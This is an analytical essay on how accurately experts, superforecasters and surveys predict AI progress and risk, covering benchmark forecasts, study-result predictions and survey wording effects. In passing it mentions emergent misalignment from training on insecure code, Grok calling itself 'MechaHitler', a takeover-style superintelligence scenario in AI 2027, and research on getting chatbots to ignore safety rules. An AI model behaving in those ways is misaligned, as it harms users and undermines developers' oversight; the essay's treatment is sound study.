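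Minerva appeared while XPT participants were finishing their initial forecasts. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters still gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that AI achieved.

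Steinhardt did better when he made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. He had earlier believed, based on informal conversations, that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did. After comparing written forecasts, he ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters and concluded that experts deserve more trust when they state numbers and have something to gain from being right. The ranking was provisional because the XPT had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, but the institute's later scoring of the benchmark questions supports it.

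LEAP, the institute's newer panel, has so far made similar errors. According to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has surveyed the panel monthly since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. The panel includes more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute intends to find out whose forecasts are most accurate. Anyone can check the outcomes of most questions, but for one, panellists had to predict each other's later opinions, which led to a dispute about what the answers meant.

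In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the question for 2026 will resolve at that figure or higher. According to a reader's comment below the post, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, so the expert forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems.

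In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The forecast used METR's measure of task length, which is the time a human expert would need. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question stays open until the end of 2026, but the record cannot fall, so the public's median is already too low. The other two medians are less than half an hour above the new record. On a similar measure that requires only 50% reliability, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a personal forecast made in mid-January that already seemed clearly too low by early March.

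### A survey that came closer

A survey of forecasts for 2025 came considerably closer to what happened than the earlier forecasts, which repeatedly underestimated AI's progress. AI Digest, a publication about AI trends, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Almost three-quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave a chance above 10% that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

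The starting scores below include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while people were still answering. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
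| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch's reviewer suspects that some respondents ignored the existing trend and that others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores. He described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the result was 66.3%, but Epoch later revised the result to 72.6%, almost 13 points above the forecast.

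The median forecast on FrontierMath was excellent overall, but the errors were larger for forecasts made before and after o3 when taken separately. The median was around 30% below the eventual result before o3 and around 10% above it afterwards, as forecasters responded to the sudden jump by expecting too much further progress. They also expected too much progress on SWE-Bench Verified, so they did not underestimate AI on every benchmark.

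Revenue was the largest proportional underestimate, with the companies earning almost twice the median forecast. This was partly because respondents started from an outdated figure. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, the fastest growth many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, with a median forecast more than three times the actual share.

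About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that did contain it varied from 58% on revenue to 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, and averaged about 77% over the seven questions. That is close to 80%, and shows much less overconfidence than Tetlock found among political experts. But seven outcomes that were not independent are too few to establish that these respondents were well calibrated, however many people made forecasts.

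### Predictions that ran ahead of events

Forecasts of human-level AI have often erred in the opposite direction, by predicting it too early. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 timelines from a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would match humans in 15 to 25 years. Anyone who predicted this in 1970 expected human-level AI by 1995. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

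Repeating the same interval is not always a mistake, because evidence can move a forecast closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The newer date was 24 years away, which fits the old pattern. The review leaves open whether the researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit.

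Some recent public predictions of AI progress were too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of claims checked against what happened, rates as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a handful of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) during 2025, but none did. Striking public claims like these are weak evidence of how people in AI usually forecast, because cautious predictions attract less notice.

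*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's figures for 2025 with events. It estimated that overall progress on these quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and it judged most of the scenario's descriptions of events to be on track.

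The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. They were first averaged within categories, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. Giving every prediction equal weight would have raised the mean pace to 0.75 and the median to 0.84. Progress was especially slow on SWE-Bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

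For METR's task lengths, the forecast's grade depends on what counts as the prediction. AI systems advanced at 0.66 times the pace shown on the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the underlying model.

*AI 2027* is a single story without a probability attached to each event, so slower progress than it described does not show that the authors' probabilities were badly calibrated. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for concrete detail. The scenario's overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The grading does support moving the scenario's dates later. At 0.65 of its pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027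 and mid-2029, and the authors push this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. The authors graded their own work, so they may have been generous on the descriptive parts.

Benchmark forecasts can be too low while forecasts of human-level AI are too early, because developers can work directly on raising a benchmark score, whereas matching people at every task requires progress on many abilities that nobody has turned into a test. Errors also depend on who is forecasting. Hypermind's forecasters missed the MATH score by 38 points over less than a year, while the AI Digest respondents, who already expected rapid progress, had much smaller errors on most benchmarks. A group's errors may therefore reflect its outlook on AI more than its forecasting skill, and an outlook that led to accurate forecasts in 2025 could lead to large errors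 in a year when progress slows.

### Why benchmark forecasts barely test judgments of danger

A forecaster who was right about the pace of AI could still be badly wrong about its danger. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AI far more capable than humans will exist this century and, if it does, a 1% chance that it will cause human extinction. Her overall estimate is 0.4%, close to the XPT superforecasters' median. If fast benchmark progress convinces her that such AI is certain to arrive, her estimate rises to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%. To reach 3%, she would also have to raise her estimate of the extinction risk once such AI exists. Faster progress might give her some reason to do so, because it leaves less time for precautions, but she cannot work out from benchmark scores how much to raise it.

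Benchmark results do not settle when powerful AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can also agree on next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch gives the example of Lifland, who expects powerful AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, partly because he considers benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. In the XPT, too, near-term accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

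The AI Digest survey did include questions closer to danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could contribute to several kinds of serious harm, and respondents forecast whether those ratings would rise during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving a Brier score of

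(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

A forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three outcomes are too few to judge anyone's calibration. On the question with the largest miss, many respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, according to Epoch. A fourth question, about AI's power to persuade people, never resolved because OpenAI removed the category. A higher rating is a company's judgment of what its model could do, so even a perfect score would not show that a forecaster can predict actual harm.

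Claims about whether AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend, are even harder to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer behave as alarmingly as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters could not decide whether this counted against them, because users had partly prompted it. A reader commented on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Even a long period without accidents would not show that a model is aligned, because it might not have met the situation in which it would fail.

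More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought a no was likely. The question is about when such AI will arrive, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

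## Experts' predictions of study results

Researchers can also test expert judgment by asking experts to predict the result of an experiment. The result usually arrives within months, so experts who make such predictions regularly could get the feedback that forecasts of catastrophe lack. The questions also resemble those that scientists face when they decide what to work on.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested how well people could forecast the results of their own experiment. Online workers did a tedious task under 18 conditions, some offering payment for output and others appealing to motives such as altruism. The conditions differed mainly in the wording of one paragraph, as the two economists explain in VoxEU. Academic experts and non-experts then forecast how much work people would do under 15 of the conditions.

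The experts' average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Averages do well because individual errors in opposite directions cancel, as this identity shows:

(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the forecasts

If one expert predicts 10, another predicts 30 and the answer is 22, their squared errors are 144 and 64, which average 104. The average of their forecasts is 20, which has a squared error of 4. The difference between 104 and 4 is the variance of the two forecasts, 100.

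Experts as a group forecast the amounts of work more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. Someone choosing between two policies mainly needs the ranking. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more experience of similar settings were no more accurate than other experts.

In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform from 2020 to 2024. The platform had gathered 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters on average expected larger effects than the studies found, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy.

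Across these projects, people who felt more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, but DellaVigna and Pope had listed confidence among the signs of an accurate forecaster in the earlier experiment. Confidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing whom to believe. Past accuracy is a better one, since forecasters who did well on one study tended to do well on others.

### AI tools for experienced programmers

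The best-known AI case is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers estimated how long every task would take with and without AI. Economists and machine learning experts read a detailed description of the study and predicted its overall result.

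Every group expected AI to save time, but it made the work slower. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
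| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so chance is unlikely to explain errors this large. Averaging the experts' predictions would not have helped much. If two experts had predicted savings of 30% and 46%, their average of 38% would have missed by 57 percentage points, compared with 49 and 65 points for the separate predictions.

The programmers' own error is more troubling in one respect, because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had saved them time. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which nobody can observe on a single task, because no one can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. People who judge whether a safety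 measure has worked have the same difficulty.

The economists and machine learning experts had some reason to predict a saving, because earlier experiments had found that AI shortened programming work by 21% and 56%, though on artificial tasks. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' study worked on large, mature projects they knew very well, which left less for AI to add. Each expert gave only a single number, so the study cannot show whether they were overconfident. An expert who predicted a saving of 38% but thought anything from a large saving to a moderate loss was plausible would have been inaccurate without being badly calibrated.

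A second METR experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, makes the lesson less clear. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Another 47 programmers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. This is because some programmers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

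The original forecasts were still wrong, since they were about a trial of early-2025 tools. But given these results, experts who expected more broadly that AI would substantially speed up programming may have been wrong only about when this would happen.

### Choosing the better research idea

Predicting which of two methods will work better is closer to what AI safety researchers do when they plan a project. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned published papers into questions of this kind. Each question described two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and the task was to predict which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks.

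Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and assigned five to each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The researchers judged 45 pairs in total and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority view was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. An AI system that they had trained on the outcomes of earlier research was right on 29 pairs (64.4%).

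Forty-five pairs are too few to prove that the researchers had no skill. Someone who is right 60% of the time would still get 22 or fewer correct in about one test in twelve. Wen and colleagues also call these pairs a challenging subset, and their system scored 77% on the full collection, so the researchers might have done better on ordinary pairs. Scientists who choose their own projects can think for longer than nine minutes and run a small trial first.

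Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but this isn't evidence that some of them had the skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best performers using the same pairs on which they scored them. If five people flip coins on nine pairs each, the highest scorer will get about 69% right on average. Finding out whether the best researchers were skilled or lucky would require testing them on new pairs.

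Experts may know which results they can predict, even when they can't predict most of them. In a test reported in *SciPredict* (2026), experts forecast the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences and were right only about 20% of the time. But they were right 80% of the time on the questions they had rated most feasible to predict, and 5% of the time on those they had rated infeasible. If AI safety researchers can also tell which results are predictable, their judgment that nobody can predict a result may be more useful than their guess about it.

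### Virology tests and novices in a laboratory

Experts made opposite mistakes in two studies of biological risk. In the first, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

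The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), reports a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site of what people could do with AI's help. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

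In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
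| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The two results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial measured both rates imprecisely. The 12% forecast for the internet-only group is within the margin of error, but the 27% forecast for the group with language models is outside it, since a true rate above about 13% would rarely produce so few successes.

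Superforecasters came closest on both figures and virologists did worst, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Virologists were closer than superforecasters, however, on the relative effect of AI. The trial found that language models did not improve novices' success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third and the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how much novices can do in a laboratory, with or without AI, perhaps because skills that virologists use every day seem easy to them.

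Together with the programming trial, these cases suggest that experts underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate how much it will then help people in practice. Forecasters of benchmark scores have often made the first mistake. The second resembles a general tendency to expect large effects, which DellaVigna and Vivalt found in social science. In both AI trials, a prediction of no effect would have been more accurate than every group's forecast, but two trials are too few to establish a general rule.

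### Surprising results attract attention

Studies that surprise experts get more publicity than studies that confirm what they expected. Suppose experts give 80% ranges for the results of 100 studies and are perfectly calibrated, so that 20 results fall outside their ranges. If journalists report all 20 of these but only a quarter of the other 80, half of the reported results will be outside the experts' ranges.

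The decision to collect forecasts can introduce the same bias. Researchers discovered that training a model further on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed by the discoverers before publication found this highly unexpected. This case is closer to AI safety than the others, but if teams run such surveys mainly when they have a striking result, the surveys will usually show that experts are surprised.

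This objection applies less to the METR and Active Site forecasts, because the researchers collected them before the results were in. Publicity may still explain why the METR case is so much better known than studies that experts predicted correctly. DellaVigna and Vivalt avoid most of the problem by counting every project on their platform. They judge experts less harshly, finding that their forecasts were too high but informative. Their collection still depends on which researchers chose to post a project, and it covers only social science.

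The number of forecasters adds little evidence, because METR's 88 outside experts had probably read much of the same research and their forecasts were all about a single result.

### When a wrong guess should change a wider view

A mistaken prediction matters for someone's view of AI risk only if that view depends on the result. Parry and colleagues checked whether it did by asking their participants, before and after the trial, about the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 of 77 participants who answered both times, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

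Participants also said what they would conclude if a future trial had a different result. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without them, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of those with language models succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, about four times the original median. The middle half of the original estimates varied far more, from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so most of the disagreement must come from beliefs that the trial did not test. These might include how many people want to cause an outbreak and how often an attempt would succeed.

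These predictions don't show that people's wider views are sound. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team on the virology test. AI later matched that team. Participants in Parry and colleagues' later study nevertheless gave a median starting estimate of 0.3%, on a question that counted slightly more kinds of outbreak. The two samples differed, and some of the first group may have meant that such early success would signal rapid progress in general. But the comparison gives a reason to doubt that experts will change their minds as much as they say they would.

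### What a fair series of predictions would need

Nobody has yet run a series of this kind that would show how well AI safety experts predict study results. The organisers would first have to choose the studies without regard to their results. They could, for example, list every experiment that several laboratories plan to start in a given year, draw a random sample and publish the list. They would then report every outcome, including dull results and failed experiments.

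Experts would need to submit their forecasts before any data existed and say whether they had heard anything about the work. They should give ranges or probabilities instead of single numbers, and payment should follow a proper scoring rule. METR's payments shrank with the square of the error but could not fall below zero, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, so an expert who thought two very different outcomes were plausible could earn more by naming the more likely one than by reporting her average expectation.

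The same experts would have to forecast dozens of studies, and more if many of them used the same model or came from the same team. Superforecasters and researchers from neighbouring fields should answer the same questions, and the organisers should compare everyone's forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as always predicting no effect. Otherwise a good score might mean only that the questions were easy.

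There are many study results that experts could be asked to predict. Wen and colleagues extracted 1,585 checked pairs of ideas from conference papers for their test set, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes another large set drawn from public leaderboards. The Social Science Prediction Platform now lists 150 studies and more than 76,000 predictions, which shows that researchers will submit unfinished work for others to forecast. Experiments that bear on the dangers of AI are harder to find, since benchmark comparisons seldom do.

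The organisers could address part of this by asking experts, before each study, how each possible result would change their estimate of the risk or their choice of research strategy, and then asking again afterwards. If an expert says that no result would change her view, this kind of test can't assess that view, however well she predicts the experiments.

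## Surveys of AI risk and how stable the answers are

Many commonly quoted estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from surveys, and nobody can yet check them against outcomes. A survey can still show whether people give compatible answers to equivalent questions. To test this, the organisers give one wording to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and another to the rest. Random assignment should make the two halves similar in their views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

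Such a gap sets a minimum on the error. If half the respondents expect an event in 17 years and the other half in 34, at least one answer is wrong by 8.5 years or more. If two probabilities differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Compatible answers prove much less about accuracy, because people who share a mistake can repeat it under every wording.

### The AI Impacts surveys

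AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first three rounds used almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, all of whom had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives results from the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

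AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In every round it was more than half a century later. The table shows when the respondents as a group thought the chance would reach 50%.

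| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | later than 2121 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. People asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have predicted when companies would replace the workers, although the question was about when machines could do the work. If any of these explanations is right, the two groups contradicted each other less than the dates suggest, but a reader who saw only one of the dates would misunderstand it.

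AI Impacts also varied the way it asked for dates. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For machines that can do every task, the average reached 50% in 2040 among people who named years and in 2057 among people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form of the question was more accurate, so they weighted both equally, which produced the published date of 2047.

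These effects make the surveys poor evidence for any particular year, but the surveys are still good evidence that researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. If a wording distorts the answers by the same amount in every round, the distortion cancels when rounds are compared. The 2023 dates were also earlier even using only the question form that produces later dates, which gave 34 years, compared with 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

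It is less clear what changed their minds. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Both results can be right, because the date for doing every task depends on the hardest ones. They also fit a change in general mood after the release of ChatGPT.

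The best-known question in these surveys asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is around 5%. If another 2% of respondents move up to 10%, the median doubles. A small shift like this may explain the change, since 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, compared with between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question.

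### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were shown the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of at least about 870 (the square root of 750,000).

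The institute changed both the scale and the examples, so the result does not show which mattered more. People may treat 1% as the smallest number worth writing when they answer in percentages, and may choose a similarly low probability after reading about an event as rare as a lightning strike. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

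AI experts and superforecasters think about probabilities more often than most people, and question format may affect their answers less. Their median XPT forecasts for extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38% respectively, about a factor of eight apart. A format effect of that size would be far smaller than the one found among the public, yet it could move either group's median to the other's. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than either figure, because both groups answered the same question in the same format.

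### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025 the LEAP panel considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. No single event will settle which scenario fits best, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

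Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is sure progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average vote share of 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. The second might instead answer 0% if he takes the question to be about the most likely vote share.

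The institute accepted the correction and reworded both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist's expected share does equal the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose the scenario. That chance is close to the chance of rapid progress only if the panel will largely agree about what happened. Agreement is doubtful, because people already read the scenarios differently. One critic thought that even the slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, while a member of the institute's team replied that some people thought it had already arrived.

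### Who answers

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. With so low a response rate, a modest difference in willingness to answer could change the result. Of the respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. The share among all the researchers invited would be 34% if those who held this view were twice as likely to reply as the others, and 68% if they were half as likely.

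Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is some evidence against a large non-response bias. This comparison is only possible for characteristics that the organisers know about everyone they invite, so it cannot show whether people who ignored the invitation were more or less worried about AI.

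Survey results also depend on who is invited. In 2023, respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected machines to match humans at every task 11 years earlier than the rest. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Their views may well differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by speeding up its own development.

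People who take part because the subject interests them can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University in which an audience answered a nearly identical risk question before a discussion of the subject. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the audience also answered two years later, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and was asked about "unimpeded" AI development.

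Public statements by individual researchers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates that several researchers gave after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these numbers would have no clear meaning because each man answered a different question.

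### A Delphi study and a workshop on risk models

Some researchers try to improve expert judgments by having experts respond to each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

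The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12% with practical, affordable precautions.

Saeri and colleagues do not report testing the experts' calibration or weighting their answers by performance on seed questions. They say the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that people with a forecasting record might be better calibrated. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, especially about the risks they work on. Although the discussion rounds can clear up misunderstandings, they cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

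The definition of a catastrophe was broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They concede that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Using averages probably matters too, because a few very high answers can pull an average far above the typical answer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean risk was more than three times the median.

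The experts in the study also picked the three risks that concerned them most, which allows a rough check of consistency with their severity ratings. The risk of excessive reliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth in that vote but 20th by severity. This may be because everyone chose from all the risks, while only people who claimed the relevant expertise rated a risk's severity.

Press reports can oversimplify such results. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. The experts had judged each risk separately and never estimated the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe. That chance cannot be lower than the highest estimate for a single risk, so by the panel's own figures it is at least 21.5%.

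A risk model divides a route to disaster, such as a cyberattack, into steps. An analyst estimates each step and combines the results instead of estimating the whole probability at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build such models. It gives no numerical estimates from the participants, so there are none to score or weight.

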